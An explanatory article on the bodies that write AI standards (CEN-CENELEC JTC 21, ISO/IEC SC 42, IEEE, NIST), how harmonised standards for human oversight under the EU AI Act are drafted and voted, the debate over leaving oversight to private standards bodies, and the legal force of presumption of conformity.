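# Technical standards bodies and human oversight of AI

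## The bodies that write AI standards and how a standard is made

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or guidance for a product, a process or an organisation. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are recent compared with those for plugs, toys and lifts. Legislators expect AI standards to supply, among other things, the practical detail of *human oversight*, meaning the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, legally requires such oversight for certain systems and leaves most of its practical content to standards bodies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028.

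Article 14, which is about a page long, requires companies to design the systems it covers so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An engineer cannot build from that page because it doesn't specify details such as how many seconds may pass between an alarm and the operator's reaction, or what belongs on the operator's screen. It also gives auditors no test to run or record to ask for when checking whether oversight is effective. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a legal requirement remains a general principle until somebody breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks. For oversight, they have in mind, for example, an interface through which operators can inspect the main variables behind a decision, override the output and record what they decided.

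A *provider* develops an AI system and places it on the market, while a *deployer* uses it in its own work, as a hospital does with a diagnostic tool it has bought. A *high-risk AI system* is in a category subject to the AI Act's strictest requirements, such as hiring, credit or biometrics. A *structural concern* is a worry about the combined effect of many AI systems on society, such as lost skills or dependence, rather than a fault in one system.

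### The four bodies

Four organisations matter most for oversight. CEN-CENELEC, ISO/IEC and IEEE are private, while NIST is a government agency whose guidance on AI risk is voluntary.

**CEN-CENELEC JTC 21.** CEN and CENELEC are private non-profit associations with a joint office in Brussels. CENELEC handles electrical engineering and CEN most other fields. The EU's regulation on standardisation (European Union, 2012) recognises them and the telecommunications body ETSI as the organisations that adopt European standards. Their members are national bodies, such as DIN for Germany and BSI for Britain. Some members are public institutes, and some are from outside the EU. Despite their legal recognition, CEN and CENELEC are not EU agencies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can request a standard from them, but they can refuse.

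CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about AI standards. Its members are countries, not people or companies. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), each country sends one common delegation to a joint committee, and the national bodies behind that delegation must ensure that it takes proper account of all affected interests. The chair and the secretary have no vote.

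The drafting happens a level lower, in working groups, whose members are individual experts. National bodies appoint these experts, but they serve in a personal capacity. Engineers at a software firm who want to help write the oversight standard, for example, apply to their national body. Each country, rather than its experts, votes on the finished text. The rules include advice that experts should know their country's position, so that the delegations do not later reject what the experts have written.

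Other organisations can take part without voting. CEN-CENELEC grant partner status to European organisations that represent, for example, small firms, consumers, or social and environmental interests. With the technical board's approval, a partner can send one observer to a committee and appoint experts to its working groups. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, and ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, are both active in the work on AI. European Commission officials, registered as "European Counsellors", also attend but do not write the text. The Commission describes their job as checking that drafts fit the aims of the Act and spotting quality problems early.

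**ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.** ISO and IEC, the worldwide counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, are non-governmental organisations in Geneva whose members are national bodies. They share a committee for information technology, JTC 1, which has had a subcommittee for AI, SC 42, since 2017. The American national body, ANSI, runs SC 42's secretariat, according to the cover of an ISO/IEC draft (2025). Each country that joins as a participating member has one vote on drafts, regardless of population. A draft International Standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. As in Europe, appointed experts write the drafts. SC 42 publishes International Standards and lower-ranking specifications and reports, all of which are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires them.

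The two committees overlap at the national level. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), the German catalogue entry for SC 42's draft guidance on human oversight, lists a national committee on trustworthiness as the one responsible. DIN (2026) lists the same committee for JTC 21's draft standard on the same subject. In Britain, one BSI committee, ART/1, also covers both. So a small national group can shape both the European and the international text.

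The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association based in the United States. Its members are hundreds of thousands of individual engineers rather than countries. For each project, its standards arm forms a balloting group of either individuals or companies that sign up to vote. A draft needs ballots from 75% of the group and approval from 75% of those who vote for or against it. IEEE publishes standards, recommended practices and guides. Its best-known AI work is the 7000 series, which includes a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design (IEEE 7000, from 2021). IEEE has no formal place in the European procedure, but European drafters can refer to its documents. An early JTC 21 project description on BSI's consultation site lists IEEE, alongside ISO/IEC and ETSI, as a possible source of references.

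The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of the US Department of Commerce. Its staff draft documents, invite public comment and decide what to publish; it has no members and holds no votes. Its main text on AI, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (January 2023), divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome listed under "map" is that the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. NIST is not a regulator and the framework is voluntary, though a law or contract can refer to it.

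### Requirements, guidance and types of document

Standards writers use a small set of verbs with fixed meanings. As Bisconti and Galisai explain, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. For example, a hypothetical clause might read, "The provider shall test the stop function with trained operators." If an auditor finds no such test, the provider does not conform to the standard. If the clause said "should" instead, the provider could skip the test and still conform. Drafting groups therefore often argue over a single word. Drafters also label each part of the text as either normative, meaning that it is part of what a user must apply, or informative, meaning that it only explains.

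Documents differ in rank as well. CEN-CENELEC distinguish three main types:

- A *European Standard* (EN) binds every national member to publish it as an identical national standard and to withdraw national standards that conflict with it.
- A *Technical Specification* (TS) is a fallback for cases where members cannot muster enough support for a full standard, where consensus is in doubt, or where the technology is still moving.
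- A *Technical Report* (TR) holds background information, such as survey data or an account of the state of the art.

JTC 21 works with all three. iTeh Standards' catalogue page *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* includes a specification on treating unwanted bias in machine learning and a report that surveys standards on data. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* gives the abstract of a planned report on how the European AI standards fit together. Although the report's subject is the AI Act, the abstract says it will contain no requirements or guidance and have no legal effect.

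A *harmonised standard* is a European Standard (EN) written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Many ENs are not harmonised.

### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a *standardisation request*, in which the European Commission formally orders standards for specific legal requirements and sets a deadline. The Commission made its first request for AI in 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it two years later. The replacement, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. The deadline, 31 August 2025, has long passed.

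The section on human oversight is two sentences long. It requires CEN and CENELEC to write specifications that cover every element of Article 14. An earlier passage of the decision refers to that section for special requirements on sector-specific rules, but the section contains none. The general part is more helpful, requiring each standard to include, where applicable, methods for testing and verification with criteria that an outsider can check objectively. Each standard must also offer a range of technical options so that providers can choose according to the purpose of their system. The Commission still left the drafters to work out almost everything specific to oversight.

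Once CEN and CENELEC take on a project, a *standstill* begins, during which national members may not publish national standards that would conflict with the European one. According to SBS's *How are standards drafted*, an introduction for small businesses, the aim is to concentrate effort on the common text.

JTC 21 assigns each drafting project to a working group. Working group 4, on foundational and societal aspects, handles human oversight. Each group's leader, the convenor, judges whether its experts agree enough to send the draft to the full committee. There, the chair must try for unanimity, then for consensus. Only if both fail can the countries decide by majority, with any sustained opposition recorded.

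At the **public enquiry** stage, the draft carries the prefix *prEN* and goes out for comment through the national bodies. DIN released the English text of the oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. BSI ran its own consultation, and its web page, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, shows four comments. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that the enquiry is open to all stakeholders from a member country, so people need not belong to a standards body to take part.

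Each national body gathers and balances the views in its country, then casts a vote; commenting on a draft does not itself count as voting. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* warns members that voting yes with comments is risky. Because CEN can sometimes skip the later vote, a country should approve a draft at enquiry only if it would accept the text unchanged.

**Formal vote.** The working group or the committee reviews the comments and revises the text. The committee's chair and secretary then decide when to send out the final draft, according to CEN's *Formal Vote*. The content is nearly fixed by this point. Countries can approve, disapprove or abstain, according to ITS Standards' *How we work*, an account by a CEN committee on transport systems. Technical comments that arrive with the ballots wait for the next revision.

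Large countries count for more than small ones in CEN votes. A standard that the Commission has not requested needs 55% of the votes cast, and the countries in favour must hold at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. For a requested standard, CEN counts the votes of all members and, at the same time, separately counts those of a narrower class it calls "Blue-type" members. CEN introduced this system to comply with a 2022 EU regulation, which reserves decisions on requested standards for national standards bodies.

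Under CEN's *Voting policy*, a text passes if the Blue-type members approve it, and the proposal stops if both they and the membership as a whole reject it. If the membership as a whole approves the text but the Blue-type members reject it, the technical committee has two weeks to discuss the matter before it goes to the governing technical boards. If nobody can broker an agreement there, the Blue-type members decide by weighted vote. A non-EU member like BSI can therefore help write a standard for the AI Act and vote on it, but cannot be sure that its vote will count in the end.

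Once approved, a draft standard (prEN) becomes an EN, and the national bodies publish it under their own prefixes, such as DIN EN in Germany and BS EN in Britain. It gains special standing under the AI Act only when the Commission cites it by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers.

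Before citing a standard, the Commission reviews its substance. The review centres on an annex that maps clauses of the standard to articles of the law, and consultants appointed by the Commission check that mapping, as Bisconti and Galisai describe. If the standard covers an article only in part, the drafters must note the gap in the annex. The table of contents that DIN (2026) published for the oversight draft labels such an annex "informative", which is a little misleading because the legal reach of the whole standard depends on it.

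So far, EN 18286 is the only AI standard to have completed the whole process. It covers quality management systems, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its products in line with the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the Act. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. The Commission announced the citation five days later, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard took years to draft, then just under a year to go from the start of the enquiry to legal effect.

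### How ISO and IEC texts become European standards

European committees can use international standards under two agreements. The Vienna Agreement of 1991, revised in 2001, governs cooperation between CEN and ISO. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 does the same for CENELEC and IEC and updates earlier agreements from Lugano and Dresden. A European committee can refer to an international standard, adopt it in full, or develop a text in parallel with the international body. One draft on the logging of AI systems was labelled prEN ISO/IEC 24970, with both European and international prefixes, because it was moving through the two systems together. JTC 21's official remit includes considering SC 42's standards for adoption.

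The prefixes in a standard's name, read from right to left, often show the order in which bodies published or adopted it. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI, in 2023. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN ISO/IEC 42001, and iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) records that the Slovenian national body published the European version in May 2026.

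Adopting an international standard in Europe does not make it suitable for the AI Act. The European Commission's request allows harmonised standards to build on ISO or IEC documents only where these are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions. The Commission explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it requested a new standard, which became EN 18286. Europe now has two ENs on related subjects, but only EN 18286 was written to give a legal presumption of conformity with the Act's quality management requirements. A buyer who assumes that "EN" on a certificate means compliance with the Act may well be wrong.

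### Documents on human oversight in December 2026

No cited standard yet covers Article 14. EN 18286 comes closest in status, but its subject is the provider's internal procedures. ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that the standard touches on human oversight measures. The draft prEN 18229-3 is meant for Article 14 and will contain requirements and guidance, aimed mainly at providers.

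SC 42's nearest equivalent, ISO/IEC 42105, gives only guidance and is meant for organisations of every kind. The Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025), shows that the draft went to ballot in November 2025 and that it extends an earlier specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on keeping automated AI systems controllable. In June 2026 the British catalogue entry, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42105* (2025), still listed nothing later than that draft. SC 42 has also registered a project on human-machine teaming, which is meant to contain requirements. ISO's catalogue lists it at the preparatory stage.

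ISO and IEC print a warning on their drafts that the text can change without notice and that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard. Companies can already buy the draft prEN 18229-3 from DIN, for €105.20 and up, and design to it, but they do so at their own risk.

| Document | Issuing body | Content | Status | Catalogue or database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-3, *Human oversight* | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Requirements and guidance, written to support Article 14 | Draft; German comment period closed 7 October 2026; not cited | DIN |
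| EN 18286:2026, *Quality management system* | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Requirements and guidance for providers' procedures, touching on oversight | Published July 2026; cited 14 October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| ISO/IEC DIS 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* | ISO/IEC SC 42 | Guidance | Draft of November 2025; no later edition listed in June 2026 | ISS, BSI |
| Project on human-machine teaming | ISO/IEC SC 42 | Requirements and guidance for organisations | Registered project, no public draft | ISO |
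| ISO/IEC TS 8200, on controllability | ISO/IEC SC 42 | Technical specification | Published 2024 | – |
| *AI Risk Management Framework* 1.0 | NIST | Voluntary guidance | Published January 2023 | – |

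## Three views on leaving human oversight to standards bodies

There are roughly three views on whether the EU should have left the details of human oversight to CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission, the standards bodies and some engineers think standards are the only practical way to enforce an oversight duty. Campaigners and legal scholars object that this lets private bodies, in which the regulated companies are strong, decide questions about people's rights. Trade unions and some governance researchers accept standards for products but think they are the wrong tool for contested social questions. Most of these people write about AI standards in general or bias in particular, and they discuss oversight directly in only a few passages.

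### The case for standards

The AI Act divides the work between law and standards much as EU product law has since 1985. The European Commission made this point in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The law states the required result, and companies choose how to reach it.

Bisconti and Galisai argue that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own way to prove that it meets the human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and assessors would have to judge evidence that is hard to compare from one case to the next. For example, one maker of hiring software might submit a video of a recruiter pressing the override button, while another submits a study of how often recruiters catch a bad ranking. Article 14 doesn't specify which is better, or whether either is enough. If both companies followed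 the same standard, they would run the same test and file the same kind of report.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, sets out what such a standard should contain in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (October 2024). Providers can choose from a wide range of oversight measures, including tools that help people understand the system's decisions, screens for monitoring and intervening, and training for operators. No standard can list the right measures for every system, but it can specify how providers should select measures based on the system's intended use and risks, how to implement them, and how to test whether they reduce those risks, with people taking part in the tests where necessary.

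One obvious worry about a general standard is that hospitals and railways have little in common, and Bisconti and Galisai accept this. They point out that AI is usually a component of something larger, and that the danger often lies in how people respond to it. Software that predicts equipment failure does little by itself. Its effect depends on how operators read the estimate and how repeated false alarms change their trust in it. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so a general standard can't set one threshold for every use.

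They therefore propose two layers. General standards would define families of tests, documents to keep and oversight functions to build. Sector-specific additions, which they call profiles, would supply the numbers. For oversight, a general standard might require providers to measure how quickly operators notice a wrong output, and a clinical profile might set the maximum acceptable time. They acknowledge the risk that the sector authority and the AI authority will each assume the other is checking.

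They also acknowledge that the methods are immature. The same model can give different answers to the same question, developers update models often, and many benchmarks reward shallow pattern matching. They propose requiring measured properties to stay within declared limits, rather than requiring identical outputs, and testing again after significant changes. They say this lets outsiders compare systems, notice when one gets worse and hold providers to their claims, but they don't say it makes AI safe.

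Supporters also defend the choice of who drafts the standards. The Commission argues that the work needs highly technical people with industry experience, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 had to follow the conflict-of-interest rules that the Commission applies to its own expert groups, the Commission says, companies that build AI systems could not take part, and the committee would lose much of the knowledge it needs. The standards bodies add that their process is open to others. An article in The European Files, written from inside the standards system, describes a consensus process that gives a voice to academia, industry, small firms and groups representing society. Four EU-funded partner organisations, which represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, can also attach a formal opinion to a ballot that all voters can see, according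 to the slides in CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026).

Finally, on this account, private experts write the standards, but a public authority, the Commission, decides whether to accept them. CEN and CENELEC must send it a progress report every six months. Before citing the standards, the Commission reviews them against a checklist that covers, for example, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. If the standards are inadequate, it can write its own "common specifications".

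### The case against private rule-making

The power to write common specifications slightly weakens the supporters' case. It shows that providers need an agreed method, but also that someone other than CEN and CENELEC could write it. Critics think CEN and CENELEC shouldn't write it where it involves questions of rights.

Harmonised standards used to deal with things a laboratory can test, such as whether a toy catches fire. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, observe that the EU had not previously used such standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, explains the difficulty in its investigation *Bias baked in* (January 2025). The AI Act says that the risk remaining in a system must be "acceptable", but somebody has to decide how much risk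 that is, or how much bias a system may have. Legislators normally make such choices, and judges deal with violations.

Oversight involves choices of the same kind. Suppose a benefits office assigns one official to check an AI system's decisions. The official may read the files at ten cases an hour, but the check becomes a formality at two hundred. Whoever writes an hourly limit into a standard, or leaves it out, decides how much protection claimants get.

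Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made an early version of the argument in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected much of the Act's real rule-making to happen in standardisation.

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that standards bodies face a dilemma. They could answer the open moral questions themselves, but they arguably have no mandate to do so. Or they could seek consensus among groups whose interests diverge, which may be impossible while experts still disagree about the basics. A vague standard would also give providers no guidance, while a detailed one wouldn't fit the great variety of systems and values. Davis and Schmidt's example is Article 10, on bias in data, and it applies only partly to oversight. Experts dispute what fairness means, but they can at least measure whether an operator notices a planted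 error. Someone must still decide how many missed errors are tolerable, which raises the same dilemma.

Companies and consultancies made up more than half of the JTC 21 members whom Corporate Europe Observatory could identify. A multinational can join the national standards body in each country where it has a branch, so it can be represented in several delegations. It also tends to arrive with a text already written. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so those who already have an internal policy can shape the draft from the start. A company has less to change if the standard is close to its existing policy.

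The critics' best concrete example is a dispute about the word "risk". ISO and IEC define risk in terms of an organisation's objectives. One expert who sits on both the European and the international committee said that European standards using this definition would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The expert added that nobody on the international committee challenged the definition until it came up in the European work. The episode also gives the other side some support, because people in JTC 21 noticed the problem and the Commission agreed that the definition didn't suit the Act.

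Critics also expect the finished standards to specify procedures rather than results. Shrishak objects that a company can meet every requirement and the harm may still be there. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, conceded that a focus on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce. Most providers of high-risk systems will also assess themselves. A provider could document how it chose its oversight measures, trained the operators and tested the stop button, and its customers' overseers could still approve everything.

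The public can see little of how the drafters reached their decisions. CEN and CENELEC don't publish lists of the experts, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to make experts' affiliations public, have consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

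In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She also encouraged it to press those bodies for more openness, and suggested how. The decision rejects the complaint but weakens the argument behind it only to a limited extent, because an ombudsman judges how officials run an arrangement, while the critics mainly object to the legislators' choice of that arrangement.

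Davis and Schmidt are less sure than the campaigners that a better choice existed. They grant that standards let the law stay general enough to apply as technology changes, draw on expertise that lawmakers lack and make cooperation with other countries easier. They write that criticising the decision to rely on standards bodies is easier than finding an alternative within the EU's chosen framework.

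### The case for keeping some questions out of standards

The trade unions think some subjects don't belong before a standards committee, however well balanced it is, so giving civil society more seats would not satisfy them. ETUC argued in July 2025 that inclusiveness is essential but "must not be used to justify" technical standards with social and ethical content.

Unions do support some technical standards. ETUC's part of CEN-CENELEC's slides lists work that it supports, including standards for face masks, wind turbines, hairdressers' gloves and emergency stops. An emergency stop is itself a simple form of human oversight, and unions don't want to bargain over whether it works. IndustriAll Europe's *Trade unions in standardisation-setting* (2025), a brief from the federation of industrial unions, also accepts that standards matter for specifying products and production processes.

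The unions oppose standards on matters that employers and workers settle between them. In an April resolution, ETUC (2024) opposes new standards projects that interfere with workers' and trade union matters that collective agreements and legislation handle better. The examples on its slides include ISO projects on workforce allocation and performance management. In September, ETUC (2024) proposed that the EU write such a limit into its standardisation regulation and change the word "standards" there to "technical standards".

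The argument behind this is that the experts on a standards committee don't represent the people affected, whereas unions and employers bargain on behalf of the people an agreement will cover, and legislators answer to voters. In Social Europe's *Democracy must set the standard*, Claes-Mikael Ståhl, ETUC's deputy general secretary, says that standardisation should not have free rein once it affects the exercise of fundamental rights. He also warns that workers can't bargain over decisions that shape their lives if they can't get information about them. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, takes a similar line. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* says that standards must not regulate working conditions or interfere with collective bargaining, and asks for a check of each standardisation request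 against fundamental rights before it goes out.

Suppose an employer buys a system that ranks staff for promotion. A standard can require the system to show managers the reasons for a ranking, because that is a feature of the product. The unions' principle would leave working conditions to law and bargaining, including how many rankings a manager must review in a day, whether managers are penalized for often overriding the system, and whether staff representatives can see the overrides. But the oversight's value probably depends on these conditions.

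Roberts and Ziosi, researchers at Oxford, reach a related conclusion in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (June 2025) by asking what standards bodies are good at. They interviewed 50 experts about international standards, using fairness in large language models as their case. The interviewees credited bodies like ISO and IEC with strong reputations, robust procedures and a record of influential standards. But these bodies are technocratic, and participants have to put their disagreements in technical terms. One interviewee said that discussion tends to settle on what counts as a proper procedure and leave the ethical question unresolved. An existing ISO/IEC report on bias, for instance, treats it as a special case of inaccuracy and doesn't deal directly with fairness.

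Values also differ between countries. American employers use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80% of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain. Others were more hopeful and thought standards bodies could give more general technical guidance without prescribing an ethical position.

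Gornet and Maxwell reach a similar conclusion on legal grounds. They argue that whether a system respects a right depends on context and is for courts to judge, so meeting a standard can't certify that it does.

Roberts and Ziosi add a limit unrelated to values. A standard for shipping containers needs to specify little more than dimensions and strength. But an AI system may show some important properties only after deployment, for example in how it interacts with people, and the technology changes faster than committees can agree. They argue that standards bodies should therefore keep to "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well, and describe good processes for them. Newer organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, should write the detailed tests.

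Roberts and Ziosi reject the idea of replacing the established bodies altogether, as happened with internet standards. Internet companies had to agree on common protocols or their networks would not have connected. An AI company loses much less by ignoring a standard meant to protect other people, so it needs outside pressure, which the established bodies can help supply through their links with governments and certification. Roberts and Ziosi also reject simply speeding up these bodies' procedures, since that would weaken the consensus that gives standards their authority.

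Their evidence applies to Europe only indirectly. They studied one issue and warn against generalising from it to all of advanced AI. Davis and Schmidt note that European drafters should in principle find the work easier than international drafters do, because EU fundamental rights give them a common starting point.

### Where the views fit together and where they conflict

The three views are partly compatible. Someone could want a standard for the stop function, think that too many of its drafters work for providers, and prefer to leave an overseer's workload to bargaining. ETUC comes close to this position. Its representative Natalia Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that using standards for technical detail "has some advantage", but that decisions about fundamental rights can't be left to private organisations. ETUC still takes part in standards work. It leads JTC 21's task group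 on inclusiveness, and CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* records that ETUC's AI task force responded to the drafts on risk and quality management. The April 2024 resolution explains that when a project goes ahead despite the unions' opposition, they join in and try to make it friendlier to workers.

ETUC has even defended the European work. It objected that a proposed ISO standard on AI in human resource management would overlap with JTC 21's work and might set lower requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Proposal for an ISO standard on AI in Human Resource Management*.

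Bisconti and Galisai also partly agree with Roberts and Ziosi. All four want general standards to cover process and the detail to be set elsewhere. Bisconti and Galisai would put the detail in sector standards, while Roberts and Ziosi would put it in specifications from consortia and safety institutes. Those bodies can revise specifications faster, but they lack the formal standing that CEN and CENELEC have in EU law.

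The main disagreement is over whether anyone can separate the technical part of oversight from the rest. The unions' proposal depends on this separation. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks it is hard, if not impossible, and has a point. For example, whether a screen shows the system's recommendation before or after the official has read the file may well affect how often the official disagrees, even though it looks like a design detail. If the campaigners are right, a purely technical standard for oversight will involve unacknowledged social choices, and the best remedy is to open up the committee. If the unions are right, the remedy is a narrower standard, because opening up the committee lends authority to decisions it shouldn't be making.

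The drawback of a narrower standard is that somebody else must write the rules on workload and on the authority to say no, and many workplaces have no union to negotiate them. The Commission already encourages a narrower standard through its checklist, under which requirements should concern the design and properties of products, not a company's competence or resources.

Other disagreements are about facts, and evidence can at least narrow them:

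- **Legal force.** Supporters stress that harmonised standards are voluntary. Corporate Europe Observatory expects most companies to follow them anyway, as the easiest way to comply with the law.
- **Content.** The Joint Research Centre wants clear requirements and tests for oversight. Davis and Schmidt's argument predicts a text that is either too vague or too rigid.
- **Effectiveness.** Bisconti and Galisai assume that people with good information and tools can oversee a system. Shrishak's objection implies that a provider could supply both and the harm could continue.
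- **Influence.** Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission each cite a majority in JTC 21, one of companies and consultants, the other of civil society, public authorities, academics and independents.
- **Delay.** The Joint Research Centre blames the difficulty of reaching consensus. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspect large companies of stalling, while some of Roberts and Ziosi's say that newcomers reopen points that were nearly settled.
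- **Reach.** Bisconti and Galisai's method follows each system from its design to its retirement. It is unclear whether any number of such checks would reveal a loss of skill across a whole profession.

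## How far the standards bind in law and in practice

No law requires a provider to follow a harmonised standard, so supporters are right to call the standards voluntary. Corporate Europe Observatory is probably also right that most companies will follow them anyway, because Article 40 of the AI Act gives a legal advantage to those that do. The advantage varies by system. For hiring software it mostly affects the burden of proof, while for facial recognition it can determine whether an outside assessor has to approve the product.

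### How the presumption of conformity works

The July 2026 amendment left the basic rule in Article 40(1) alone, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act. The rule works as follows:

1. The Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal.
2. The provider looks up which legal requirements the standard covers. The answer is in the standard's mapping annex, Annex ZA.
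3. The provider applies the relevant clauses and keeps the evidence, such as test reports.
4. The authorities presume that the system meets the matching requirements, but only "to the extent that" the standard covers them.
5. The provider proves its compliance with all other requirements separately.

Article 40 also applies to parts of standards, so a provider can follow some clauses and claim the presumption only for those. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, whose opening pages appear in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), calls Annex ZA an integral part of the document. A provider can satisfy every clause without reading the annex, but it needs the annex to tell which legal duties it has met.

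An authority can overturn the presumption. It would probably first check whether the provider followed the standard, since the presumption doesn't apply to a provider whose test reports are missing. It would also check whether the annex lists the disputed requirement. If the provider passes both checks, the authority has to show that a system built to the standard still breaks the law. For oversight, the evidence might be logs from several customers showing that recruiters approved nearly every ranking, including absurd ones, even though the provider had run every test in the standard.

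The compliance vendor Standard Intelligence describes this as a shift in the burden of proof from the provider to the authority. That fits the ordinary meaning of a legal presumption, but nobody has tested it under the AI Act. The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the amendment postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Articles 40 to 43 do not specify how much evidence an authority needs.

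The Act's drafters expected that some standards would be inadequate. When a national authority restricts a system and notifies the Commission, Article 79 requires the authority to say whether shortcomings in a harmonised standard are a cause. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand corrective measures for a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

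If the Commission cites an oversight standard, one maker of hiring software might follow it while another designs its own oversight measures. Both assess their own products, because Article 43(2) requires no outside assessor for hiring, credit and most other sensitive uses, whether or not the provider uses a standard. The first maker's technical file lists the standard and contains the reports. The second maker's file has to describe in detail how its measures meet the law. The second maker may well have the better product, but it has to argue from the general words of Article 14 that a recruiter can oversee the system effectively, and an inspector may disagree. Designing its own measures breaks no rule, but the second maker pays more for lawyers and testing and carries more risk, which a large company can bear more easily than a small one.

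### Biometric systems and the outside assessor

The Act's biometric category covers remote identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, and also systems that sort people by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. Here standards matter more. Under Article 43(1), a provider that has applied harmonised standards to meet the requirements for high-risk systems can choose between assessing itself and going to a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. The provider loses that choice and must use the notified body if:

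- no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications, the Commission's substitute for standards, are available;
- the provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist but the provider has not applied them; or
- the Commission cited the standard with a restriction, in which case the duty concerns only the restricted part.

If the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution will use the system, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

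No cited standard covers Article 14 yet, so on a plain reading every biometric provider would need an outside assessor if the rules applied today. Once the Commission has cited prEN 18229-3 and the other missing standards, a provider that follows them can do without one. Finishing the oversight standard would therefore help to remove an independent check from some of the most sensitive systems the Act covers. The public may lose little if the standard contains objective tests that providers can't easily manipulate, but the outside assessor would be worth keeping if the standard mostly requires paperwork.

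A similar rule applies to AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. Some of those laws, such as the one on toys, let manufacturers skip the outside assessor if they have applied harmonised standards to all the relevant requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced Article 43(3) of the AI Act, which governs these products, but kept the condition that manufacturers can use this option only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If even one standard is missing, such as the one on oversight, they can't use it. The new text adds that manufacturers don't need an outside assessor merely because a product contains a high-risk AI system.

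Under Article 43(6), the Commission can also extend outside assessment to hiring, credit and the other self-assessed uses, taking into account how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

### Two rulings on whether standards are law

The Court of Justice of the EU has twice had to decide what kind of text a harmonised standard is.

In *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, October 2016), the EU court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. The court could therefore interpret the standard, even though a private association had written it. It stressed the Commission's control over the process, including "detailed monitoring" of the drafting and a check of the final draft. The case arose after floors cracked in a Dublin building and the builder sued the supplier of the stone fill, which contained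 pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court about the European standard for such stone.

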